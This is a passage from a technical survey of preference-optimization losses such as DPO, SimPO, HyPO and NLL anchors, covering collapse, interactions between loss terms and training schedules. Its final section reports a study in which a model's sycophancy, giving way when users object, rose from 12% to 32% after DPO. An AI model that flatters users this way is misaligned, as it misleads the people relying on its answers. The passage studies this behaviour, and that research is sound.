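*Mitigating Mismatch* proposes a compromise called Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. Let Δ be the policy's log-likelihood of y+ minus that of y−, and Δ_ref the same difference under the reference. DPO uses Δ − Δ_ref, and HyPO replaces this with

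Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)

HyPO is identical to DPO when the reference already favours the chosen response. When the reference favours the rejected response, HyPO trains on Δ alone. In the example above, it applies a strength of 0.73, as a loss without a reference would. This correction is still needed with a better reference, because even a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO favoured the rejected response in about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs.

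With identical settings, HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. The paper's main results are much stronger, but they come from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained reference and an additional margin of 10. On Llama-3 models, this version scored an average of 8.9 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the improvement.

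HyPO has three weaknesses. According to its own paper, it trains on a wrong label more strongly than DPO does when the reference ranks the two responses correctly. It also sums log-likelihoods over tokens, so the reference may give a rejected response the higher score merely because that response is shorter. And like DPO, it does not address likelihood displacement, so a developer who needs an anchor with DPO would need one with HyPO too.

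### Comparing the losses after tuning

Meng and colleagues tuned each loss on four models, starting every loss from the same fine-tuned checkpoints. The table gives the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The "Base" models had only a short SFT phase on public chat data, and the "Instruct" models are the developers' own chat versions.

| Loss | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
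|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

The best and the worst results both come from losses without a reference model, so the lack of one does not explain the ranking. The two anchored losses did worse than DPO on every model. But such rankings depend heavily on the setup. In *Mitigating Mismatch*, for example, CPO scored 22.3% on the Llama-3 base model, twice its score here.

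Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, isolated the effect of ORPO's supervised term. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured the same win rate:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 13.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO's odds term alone | 24.1% |
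| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

ORPO worked much better when the supervised training came first and the preference term then ran without an anchor. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the anchor may be redundant, because one can rewrite the odds term to include −log P(y+). But the rewritten version also contains a term that offsets this one when both odds fall together, so it does not replace an anchor. A more likely explanation is that the anchor was too heavy. The best weight in their search was equivalent to λ = 1, the lightest anchor they tried, and even that was about as strong as the preference push at the start of training.

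They then gave all the losses an SFT phase and the same search over β and learning rates. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts, were 19.0% for DPO, 21.5% for SimPO and 20.9% for ORPO's odds term, each with a margin of error of about two points. On a summarization task, all three won between 90% and 92% of comparisons. Comparing the two responses with each other mattered more than using a reference. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, losses that pushed each response towards a separate target did worse.

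The reference model did seem to help models with little prior fine-tuning. When the SFT phase used only 1–5% of the chat dataset, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO. With 10% or more, every method came close to its full-data result.

These all measure the quality of trained behaviour, and there is less evidence about other abilities. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) report GSM8K scores of 41.8% after DPO and 36.6% after SimPO on Mistral-7B, and 55.5% and 53.0% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on ARC-Challenge hardly differed. This suggests that SimPO's better chat scores can come with somewhat worse performance in mathematics.

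### A shift that chosen and rejected responses share

*ECHO* examines what happens inside a model when a preference loss has nothing to limit it. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. Their main loss, per-token ranking, scores responses by average log-likelihood without a reference model. When there are only two responses, this loss is SimPO without the target margin. They used a β of 0.12 for most of these lists, far below the values recommended for SimPO.

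After 504 steps, or three passes over the data, the model scored the best response highest in 99.5% of unseen lists. But 96% of its own answers had degenerated, almost all repeating the meaningless token "textt". Of the 17 base models tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times this training budget.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared the final hidden embedding at each position before and after training. They averaged the change over the positions of many rejected responses and called the result the common-mode offset. The offset was nearly the same across prompts. It was also similar for chosen and rejected responses, with cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.996, so training had moved the model's representations of all this text in almost the same direction.

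This shared shift has little effect on a loss that uses only differences. Suppose a useless token scores 20 below the model's preferred token at every position, and the shift raises its score by 30. The useless token now takes nearly all the probability, and the log-likelihood of every other token falls by about 10. The average log-likelihood per token therefore falls by about 10 for both the chosen and rejected responses, and the margin between them stays the same.

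Measurements on real models were close to this. In four runs that collapsed, adding the offset to the base model's embeddings lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural log-likelihood). It changed the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on an average list.

Li and colleagues tested whether the offset causes the collapse in four ways:

- They split the change at each position into the offset and a remainder, and added each to the base model separately. The offset alone made the useless token the most likely one at nearly every position in the rejected responses. The remainder rarely did.
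- They subtracted the offset from the rejected responses' embeddings before computing the loss, so that a larger offset could no longer lower the rejected scores. The Llama-2 model trained this way did not collapse onto one token.
- They added the offset from a collapsed model to an untrained copy, and the copy collapsed on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect.
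- They subtracted half of the offset's effect on the token scores of a collapsed model. The share of degenerate answers fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the offset causes this kind of collapse. Removing the offset made the model write normal text again, but the model did not give answers in the required format.

### How far each loss pushes

The offset grew under every loss that Li and colleagues examined, including DPO, but it did not always cause a collapse. Collapse depends on what they call the dose, which is how much the offset raises a token divided by how far that token originally trailed the model's preferred one. In 510 training snapshots, no token took over most positions while its median dose was below one. A dose above one did not always lead to collapse, as Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 and still produced fluent text.

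They explain the differences between losses by each loss's "demand", the margin per token at which it practically stops pushing. They set this point at a scaled margin of 5, where the update strength has fallen to about 1% of its value at zero margin. The demands on UltraFeedback, whose responses average 182 tokens, are then:

- Per-token ranking at β = 0.12: 5/0.12, or about 42 nats.
- SimPO at β = 2.5 and γ = 1: (5 + 1)/2.5, or 2.4 nats.
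- DPO at β = 0.1: 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats.

The table shows the results on UltraFeedback. Training started from the Llama-2-7B base model, except in the two rows marked SFT, which use Llama-3-8B. The budget is a multiple of three passes over the data. The win rate is how often a public reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Loss | Budget | Demand | Dose | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
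|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from an SFT checkpoint | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from an SFT checkpoint | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
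| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to per-token ranking made almost no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO avoids collapse because of its low demand, which comes from summing log-likelihoods over a whole response.

SimPO's win rate was low at the normal budget for a different reason, because many of its answers were strings of unrelated words. Few counted as degenerate, since they did not repeat themselves. The offset alone did not reproduce this incoherence. SimPO did far better when training started from its paper's own SFT checkpoint and used the recommended settings, and the resulting 63% win rate better reflects how people use it. At three times the budget, it ordered more held-out pairs correctly (75%, up from 67%), but its win rate fell to 34%. DPO did well even without prior fine-tuning, so the missing SFT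 phase only partly explains SimPO's poor results from base models.

Demand does not explain everything either. Per-token ranking at β = 10 has a demand of only 0.5, close to DPO's, yet its answers degraded in the same way as SimPO's. DPO at β = 0.0003 has a demand of about 90 by the same formula, but its dose stayed below one. The study reports no low-demand run that averaged over tokens and used a reference, so a reference may still help against this more diffuse damage, even though it did not prevent collapse onto a single token.

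### How far the anchor reached

Li and colleagues also tested whether keeping likelihoods from falling prevents the collapse. They trained Llama-2-7B on the driving lists for 1,512 steps, three times the base budget. They compared an NLL term on the best response with DPO-Positive and with N-DPO, which pulls length-normalized likelihoods towards the reference. Released probability is the probability that tokens lost during training, measured along the rejected responses. The middle column gives the share of it that went to a single token.

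| Added term | Released probability on one token | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |

With the NLL term, the model's answers looked almost entirely healthy. But inside the rejected responses, one rare token still received most of the released probability, nearly as much as the 74% in a run of similar length without the term. According to Li and colleagues, when an NLL term prevents immediate collapse, the useless token becomes dominant at positions after the desired answer, where the term has no text to train on. A model that stops at the end of its answer never reaches those positions.

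This fits the earlier analysis of how an anchor affects each update. The anchor protected its own text and similar answers, which are most of what users see in many applications, but it did little to preserve the model's behaviour after other text. A developer who samples only ordinary answers would miss this problem. A developer would be more likely to find it by letting the model continue past the end of its answer, or by giving it the beginning of a rejected response to complete.

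Penalizing the offset directly did affect those contexts. Combining this penalty with the NLL term and subtracting the offset from the rejected side of the loss reduced the 71% to 20%, and an ordinary token then had the largest share. But 6–12% of answers were degenerate, more than with the NLL term alone.

On UltraFeedback, answer quality depended mainly on the NLL anchor. Models trained to rank four responses won 64% of comparisons with their base model when the loss included an NLL term with λ = 1. With offset control and no NLL term, the win rate was 17%. With both, it was 52% at λ = 0.1 and 65% at λ = 1. But the base models had not learned to follow instructions, so much of this benefit may come from SFT.

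SFT also produces a shared offset. When Li and colleagues trained only on the chosen responses, the offset reached about 60% of its size in the collapsed driving run, but it raised no token by more than 3.4 nats. An anchor can therefore add to the shift in a model's representations while making that shift less harmful.

Most configurations in the study had only one run. The comparison between losses mostly started from base models and did not include CPO or ORPO. The most severe collapses occurred at a β that few developers would choose for a length-normalized loss. The results are therefore better evidence of how these losses fail than of how often they fail in ordinary use.

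If the goal is to preserve prior behaviour, the evidence favours keeping the reference model unless its memory and compute requirements are a real obstacle. The tuned comparisons show no consistent gain from dropping it, and DPO was more robust when the starting model had little fine-tuning or training ran long. A developer who uses SimPO can reduce the risk by starting from a well-tuned SFT checkpoint, making few passes over the data and using the recommended β. Whether to add an NLL term is a separate decision, and its weight needs tuning with either type of loss.

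The starting checkpoint remains useful even when the loss doesn't use it. With that checkpoint and the current one, a developer can compute the offset and list the tokens whose scores it raises most. In seven of the nine collapsing models that Li and colleagues followed closely, the token that eventually took over entered the top eight on this list beforehand, in some cases by more than a thousand steps. They found this by looking back at completed runs, and nobody has yet shown that the list can warn of collapse during training.

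## Combining loss terms whose effects do not add

A developer who knows what a preference loss does alone and what an anchor does alone still can't predict what the two will do together. The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction. Measuring it takes four results: one from the untrained model, and one each from models trained with only the preference loss, only the anchor, and both. For any measured outcome Y,

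interaction = Y(both) − Y(preference only) − Y(anchor only) + Y(untrained)

All four come from the earlier toy model with three responses and one parameter. The table shows the final probability of response c, about which the judge expressed no preference, at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

| | No anchor | Anchor on a |
|---|---|---|
| No preference loss | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.21 |

DPO alone adds 0.90 to the probability of c and the anchor alone adds 0.08, for a sum of 0.98. Together they add only 0.11, so the interaction is −0.87. The anchor alone raises c's probability slightly, but adding it to DPO lowers c's final probability by 0.79.

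A developer deciding whether to add an anchor to DPO needs only the bottom row. The interaction matters for predicting a new recipe's effects from experiments on its parts, or for finding out which term caused a change in off-target behaviour.

It also depends on when one measures. The next table follows the same runs under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.

| Change in c after | DPO only | Anchor only | Both | Interaction |
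|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | +0.0118 | +0.0316 | +0.0463 | +0.0029 |
| 10 steps | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.11 | −0.14 |
| Training to the end | +0.90 | +0.08 | +0.11 | −0.87 |

After one step, the two terms together raise c by slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, but after ten steps they raise it by less than half of that sum.

### Why the effects do not add

Within a single step of plain gradient descent, the two terms' effects on the parameters add, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. In the toy model's first step, DPO alone lowers the parameter h by 0.05, the anchor alone lowers it by 0.125, and the joint loss lowers it by 0.175. The small interaction in the first row appears only when the softmax turns h into probabilities.

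From the second step on, each term's gradient depends on parameters that the other term has helped to change. In DPO, the anchor affects the preference gradient through the margin. Suppose that DPO alone reaches a margin of 20 on some pair, while an anchor holds the margin at 10 in the joint run. At β = 0.1, the preference push w is then 0.012 with DPO alone and 0.027 in the joint run, so the anchor has more than doubled the push it was meant to restrain.

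The optimizer adds another source of interaction. Adam, the most common one, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so a steady gradient produces a step of about the same size regardless of its magnitude. If the preference loss gives a parameter a steady gradient of 0.01 and the anchor gives it 0.10, each loss alone moves the parameter by one learning rate per step, and so do the two together. If the gradients have opposite signs, adding the steps from the separate runs predicts no movement, but the joint run moves the parameter by a full learning rate in the anchor's direction. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, has a similar effect. With a limit of 1, two parallel gradients of length 0.8 pass unchanged in separate runs, but in a joint run their sum of 1.6 is shortened to 1.

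The softmax makes the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so no response can exceed 1. If the effects in the toy model added, c would end with a probability of 1.08. This limit explains only 0.08 of the interaction of −0.87, however. Most of the rest comes from conflicting gradients, because the joint run stops where opposing gradients on h, each about 0.049 in size, cancel, even though neither loss is at its own minimum.

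Two terms that are both meant to protect the model can also conflict. In *ECHO*, adding offset control to an NLL term made degenerate answers more common.

### A comparison with all four arms

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, ran the full design. They had ALMA-7B-R, a translation model already trained on preferences, translate millions of English sentences. An automatic detector picked out the rare translations that had little to do with their source. They used each of these as a rejected response and paired it with a better translation sampled from the same model. Their loss was a version of CPO that accounts for how much better the chosen translation is.

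The table gives the number of hallucinated translations among roughly half a million sentences per language.

| Target language | Starting model | Preference term only | NLL only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

The two loss terms interact strongly in the Russian row. With the preference term alone, almost a fifth of the translations were hallucinations. The NLL term alone removed about a third of the hallucinations, but the two terms together left only two. Russian accounts for almost all of the difference between the average hallucination rates across languages, which were 3.556% with only the preference term and 0.005% with both. In the other four languages, the preference term removed most of the hallucinations without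 an anchor.

In Czech, German and Icelandic, the NLL term alone made hallucinations more common, but adding it to the preference term made them rarer. Testing the NLL term only on its own would therefore have wrongly suggested leaving it out, although some of the hallucination counts are very small.

In the Chinese row, the size of the interaction depends on the scale. Of 2,178 hallucinations, the preference term alone removed 2,004 and the NLL term alone removed 1,247. These add up to more than 2,178, so the interaction is large when measured in counts (+1,146). It disappears when measured in ratios. The preference term alone left 8.0% of the hallucinations and the NLL term alone left 42.7%. Multiplying these shares predicts that 74 hallucinations would remain with both terms, and 73 did.

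Tang and colleagues tuned the settings of each arm separately. This is a fair way to find the best recipe, but it makes the interaction of the losses hard to separate from differences in settings between the arms. They also tuned mainly on sentences where the starting model had already hallucinated, 186 of them for Russian, so the tuning may have missed new failures on other sentences.

Training with both terms lowered general translation quality from 81.8 to 80.8, and mixing in the starting model's earlier preference data brought it back up to 81.6. The four-arm table doesn't show which term caused the loss, because it covers only hallucinations.

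Xu and colleagues also trained with each term of CPO alone, and using both terms together gave the best translations. That result does not establish that the terms interact, since two helpful terms whose effects add would also do best together.

### What removing one term can show

Most papers on combined losses instead report ablations that remove one term at a time from the full recipe. With two terms, this covers every combination if the paper also reports the starting model. With three or more, every run contains at least two terms, so the results can't separate the interactions.

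The results still contain some information. If the effects were purely additive, the drops from removing each term would sum to the recipe's total gain. With interactions, a drop includes every interaction that the missing term takes part in, so the sum counts each pairwise interaction twice, each three-way interaction three times, and so on. Subtracting the total gain leaves

excess = all pairwise interactions + 2 × three-way interactions + 3 × four-way interactions + …

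An excess far from zero shows that some terms interact, but not which ones. An excess near zero can mean that no terms interact or that several interactions cancel out.

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine an anchor with two other parts in a loss without a reference model:

- The anchor is 0.1 × NLL on the chosen response.
- A floor penalizes very unlikely tokens in the rejected response. Its penalty is 0.1 × softplus(−log π − 1.25)^2.5 per token, averaged over the response, where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of max(0, z). A token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 2.1.
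- The preference term is max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5 × (Δ − 1)), where Δ is the difference in average log-likelihood per token. The first factor is a hard margin that turns the term off once Δ reaches 1.5. The second is a soft margin that weakens it as Δ passes 1.

The floor addresses damage that an anchor on the chosen response does not. Rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, and Afanasyev and Iov argue that suppressing them without limit also suppresses valid syntax and reasoning.

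The SLIME experiments used a third of UltraFeedback to fine-tune Gemma3-4B and the rest for preference training. The fine-tuned model scored 4.71 on MT-Bench, and preference training raised this to 6.15 with SLIME, 5.15 with DPO and 5.03 with SimPO. On Arena-Hard, the fine-tuned model scored 7.6. SLIME raised this to 13.1 and DPO to 11.8, while SimPO lowered it to 0.7.

| Variant | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
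|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| No anchor | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| No floor | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| No soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| No hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Removing the anchor lowered scores the most on both benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the drops from removing each part sum to 1.95, more than the total gain of 1.44, so the parts seem to reinforce each other. On Arena-Hard, the drops sum to 5.6 and the total gain is 5.5, about what additive effects would produce.

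Noise could explain the disagreement, because Afanasyev and Iov used a single random seed. When they varied the exponent in the floor, MT-Bench scores were 5.76 at 2.0, 6.15 at 2.5 and 5.66 at 3.0. Such a narrow peak looks more like luck than a real optimum, and every drop in the ablation is measured from that peak. Two of the other exponents scored lower than the run with no floor, so the floor's benefit is uncertain. They also did not test the anchor alone. The anchor trains on chosen responses that were not in the earlier fine-tuning data, so part of its benefit may come from additional SFT.

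A training method for audio models shows the opposite pattern. In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2-Audio to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. Their loss adds two terms to DPO. One makes the correct answer more likely with the real recording than with a distorted one. The other, an anchor, pushes the correct answer's likelihood above its reference value.

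The full loss raised validation accuracy from 56.0% to 71.4%. Accuracy was 64.0% without the anchor, 68.9% without the comparison of recordings, and 70.4% without the DPO term. These three drops from 71.4% sum to 10.9 points, 4.5 less than the full gain of 15.4. This suggests that the terms overlap and partly replace one another, although Cosgrove and colleagues describe them as highly complementary. The DPO term added only one point once the other two were present, but this is weak evidence of what it would do alone.

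### Joint, alternating and sequential training

A developer can also apply the two losses at different times, either by finishing training on one before starting on the other (sequential training) or by switching between them (alternating training).

With small steps, alternating between SFT and DPO batches is nearly the same as training on the sum of the two losses. An SFT step followed by a DPO step moves the parameters by both gradients, and the only difference is that the second gradient is computed at slightly different parameters. Alternating also doesn't remove a conflict between the losses, since it applies the opposing updates in turn. A large difference between the results of joint and alternating training is a reason to suspect that something else differed too.

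In *LookAlike*, for example, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write wrong options for school mathematics questions. Given a description of a student's error, the model had to produce the matching wrong answer. In a second task, it had to describe the error behind a given answer. The rejected responses came from the model's own mismatched outputs. Every DPO run started from the SFT model. The table gives average accuracy over five splits of the data.

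| Training | Wrong answers | Error descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| DPO | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| DPO + NLL | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| SFT and DPO, alternating by batch | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| SFT and DPO, alternating by epoch | 51.6% | 56.6% |

Parikh and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the joint loss to conflicting gradients, but did not measure them. A simpler explanation is that the joint loss included less SFT. It gave the NLL a weight of at most 0.005, whereas the alternating runs trained on the NLL at full weight with the same learning rate, which is closer to λ = 1. Alternating by epoch also added an epoch of SFT after each epoch of DPO. The comparison is good evidence that more supervised training helped on this task, but it only weakly supports the claim that alternation is better than a joint loss with a suitable λ.

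A clearer disadvantage of sequential training is that the later loss can undo the effect of the earlier one. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that for some datasets, sequential training never approaches the best trade-off between SFT and DPO, however long it runs. Choosing one of the two losses at random at each step does approach it, with a gap that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. The proofs assume convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but the losses of deep networks are not convex.

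The same study trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on GPT-4's answers to general instructions and with DPO on human preference data. It also tested a method that always trains on whichever loss is further above its own minimum, after weighting. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to the chosen responses in the preference data.

| Training | 25% DPO | 50% DPO | 75% DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
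| SFT, then DPO | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Joint loss | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Random alternation | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Loss further from its minimum | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 72% and 76% in every run, but the models' answers differed in style. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequentially trained model replied with a few joking fragments, while the others listed the equipment in the style of the SFT data. DPO was the last stage of the sequential training and had apparently replaced much of that style. When the order was reversed in experiments with a smaller model, the resulting model was biased towards SFT instead.

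The budgets were not quite equal. Joint training processed both datasets at every step and took up to 58% longer, and only the joint and alternating runs could stop early. The runs on each loss alone served only to find its minimum, and the study reports no win rates for them, so readers can compare the schedules but cannot compute an interaction.

Still, the gap of at least 18 points between sequential training and the other methods is large. This result agrees with the mathematics experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which SFT on the chosen solutions before DPO did not replace the anchor. A developer who wants to preserve what SFT taught should therefore keep some of the SFT data in the loss during preference training.

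Sequential training can work well when the two losses teach the same thing. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. Accuracy was 89.87% after SFT, 89.46% after DPO alone, and 90.05% after SFT followed by DPO. They ran each setting once and treat the differences as descriptive.

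The similarity arises because, with only two possible labels, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. This makes the preference loss that Feng and Yang give, which has no reference model, identical to the NLL at β = 1. They used a milder version with β = 0.2. They did not report results for an untrained classifier, but if it scored 50%, the interaction would be −39 points simply because the classifier can learn the whole task from either loss alone. A strongly negative interaction therefore does not always mean that the losses conflict.

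In other cases, the effects of successive stages nearly add. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* varied the number of SFT epochs before several rounds of DPO. The DPO rounds raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points after one epoch of SFT, 7.1 after two and 6.4 after three. The amount of SFT hardly changed DPO's contribution, even though in the same project it seemed to determine whether an NLL term inside the DPO loss helped or hurt.

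Results for models that process images are similarly mixed. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO was the most stable approach when the preference data came from other models. Adding an SFT term to the loss made training more stable, but its effect on performance depended on the task.

### Running the four arms

An experiment with unusually many seeds shows why a missing arm matters. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about financial filings, using a length-normalized DPO loss with β = 0.5 and an averaged NLL term with λ = 0.5. The anchor held the chosen responses close to their reference likelihood, and at least 96% of the margin came from the rejected responses. But average accuracy over eight seeds fell from 93.8% to 63.6% on a task that the preference data did not cover,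 sorting questions into five categories.

No run omitted the anchor, so the damage could come from the preference loss, the anchor, or their combination, and Yuan declines to choose among these. A run without the anchor would show whether the anchor reduced or increased the damage, but separating the anchor's own effect from its interaction with the preference loss would also require a run with only the anchor.

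The following design would answer the question.

1. Start every arm from the same checkpoint, with the same data order, learning rate, batch size and number of updates. When comparing schedules, also give each loss the same number of examples in every arm.
2. Fix β and λ across the arms. If each arm should also have its own best settings, run that as a separate comparison.
3. Record how far each model has moved from the start, for example by its KL divergence. Under Adam, an anchor-only run with λ = 0.1 moves almost as fast as one with λ = 1.
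4. Evaluate all arms at several matching steps. In Yuan's runs, average accuracy on the sorting task was lowest partway through training (58.7%) and then partly recovered.
5. Choose the scale in advance. For rare failures, report ratios as well as differences.
6. Repeat the three trained arms with several seeds.

Measuring the interaction takes three times as many seeds per arm as measuring one arm's change from the untrained model with the same precision. The untrained model does not vary between training seeds, but all three trained arms contribute error to the interaction estimate. If each trained arm has a standard deviation of s across n independent seeds, the standard error of the interaction is s × √(3/n).

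Final accuracy on the sorting task ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% across Yuan's seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If the other arms varied as much, eight seeds would give a 95% interval of about ±10 points around the interaction. A developer would need about 14 seeds per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 10 points, and about 56 per arm for an interaction of 5 points. With a single seed, even an apparent interaction of 25 points could be chance. Using the same seeds in every arm may reduce the number of seeds needed if a seed that gives low accuracy in one arm also tends to give low accuracy in the others.

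Each additional term doubles the number of arms, so a complete test of SLIME's four parts would need 16 arms. A developer who mainly cares about the anchor can treat the rest of the recipe as a single preference loss and run the same four arms.

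## Testing whether untrained behaviour has moved

The four arms from the previous section let a developer attribute a change to one of the loss terms, but only for behaviour they thought to measure. Most papers use knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which are a reasonable place to start if one checks the individual scores as well as the average.

### Benchmark averages can hide large changes

Im and colleagues proposed N-DPO as an alternative to anchoring the chosen response. Its penalty tries to keep the combined likelihood of the two responses where it was before training. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, π(y|x)^(1/|y|), and p_ref(y) the same quantity under the reference model. The loss is a length-normalized DPO loss plus

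λ × (log[(p(y+) + p(y−)) / (p_ref(y+) + p_ref(y−))])²

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a likelihood of 0.5. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is still 1 and the penalty is zero. If it moves them to 0.3 and 0.1, the sum falls to 0.4 and the penalty is 0.84λ. While the sum stays fixed, the margin can grow only if the chosen response gains likelihood and the rejected one loses it. Unlike an ordinary anchor, the penalty also discourages increases in the sum.

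Im and colleagues motivate the penalty with a model that has only three possible responses, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If training on the first two leaves their total at 0.7, the third must stay at 0.3. In a real language model, fixing the total probability of two recorded responses constrains the rest only loosely, as with PRO's hyper response. Geometric means also do not add up to a fixed total. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether N-DPO protects other behaviour.

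On the seven benchmarks described at the start, N-DPO changed the average score by −0.98 points for Mistral, +3.04 for Llama and +0.72 for OLMo. But gains and losses cancel in such averages. After plain DPO, Llama's average fell by only 3.25 points, even though it scored 9.6 points lower on WinoGrande and 9.5 lower on ARC-Easy, because it also scored higher on other benchmarks, including HellaSwag (by 6.4) and MMLU (by 4.7). The average size of the changes, ignoring their sign, is more useful to a developer who wants behaviour to stay the same. The table gives this average in points, along with the change in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

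| Model | Measure | DPO | N-DPO | DPO + NLL | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Size of benchmark changes | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| | Win rate | +5.5 | +7.3 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Size of benchmark changes | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| | Win rate | +2.9 | +6.1 | −14.7 | −2.9 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | Size of benchmark changes | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| | Win rate | +4.5 | +5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

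DPO-Positive preserved benchmark scores best, but it did not improve the win rate on any model, so it may have preserved the scores simply by teaching the model very little. N-DPO has the best combination of win rates and benchmark scores, but the penalty may not be the reason, because the N-DPO runs also used length normalization and three times DPO's learning rate. When Im and colleagues removed only the penalty, the win rate fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points, and they report no benchmark scores for that version.

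Scores on the same benchmark can differ between papers even for the same model. Im and colleagues measured 43.3% on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, while Blank and colleagues measured 63.8%. The test format probably explains most of this gap. If so, some of the gains after training may come from the model handling the format better rather than from greater knowledge.

The collapse of the anchored Llama model's open-ended answers is also less certain than its 4.1% win rate suggests. The paper gives two win rates for DPO + NLL on the older AlpacaEval 1, 76.4% and 93.5%, and the second exceeds the starting model's 90.0%. Still, the anchored model ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 75% for DPO, so it had not learned the preferences well.

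Changes in likelihood would have been a poor guide to these benchmark results. In the responses that Im and colleagues analysed, the average log-likelihood per token fell more under N-DPO than under DPO, by 0.48 against 0.30 on Mistral and 0.38 against 0.16 on OLMo. Yet N-DPO changed Mistral's benchmark scores much less than DPO did.

### What a student learns from two writers

Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy in Olmo 3 rose from 12% to 32%, a change that no knowledge benchmark would have revealed. The model's accuracy on the full MMLU test also rose during the DPO stage, from 56.3% to 57.5%.

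To find the cause, they had nine models write new responses to the same prompts and trained 15 students on them. For each student, one model wrote all the chosen responses and another from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. They also measured how often the writers gave way when a user objected. The best predictor of how often a student gave way was ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates of the chosen and rejected writers, which explained 76% of the variation. The table shows six of the pairs. Every student gave way 12.5% of the time before training.

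| Chosen writer | Rate | Rejected writer | Rate | ln(s_C/s_R) | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | Llama-3.2-1B | 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
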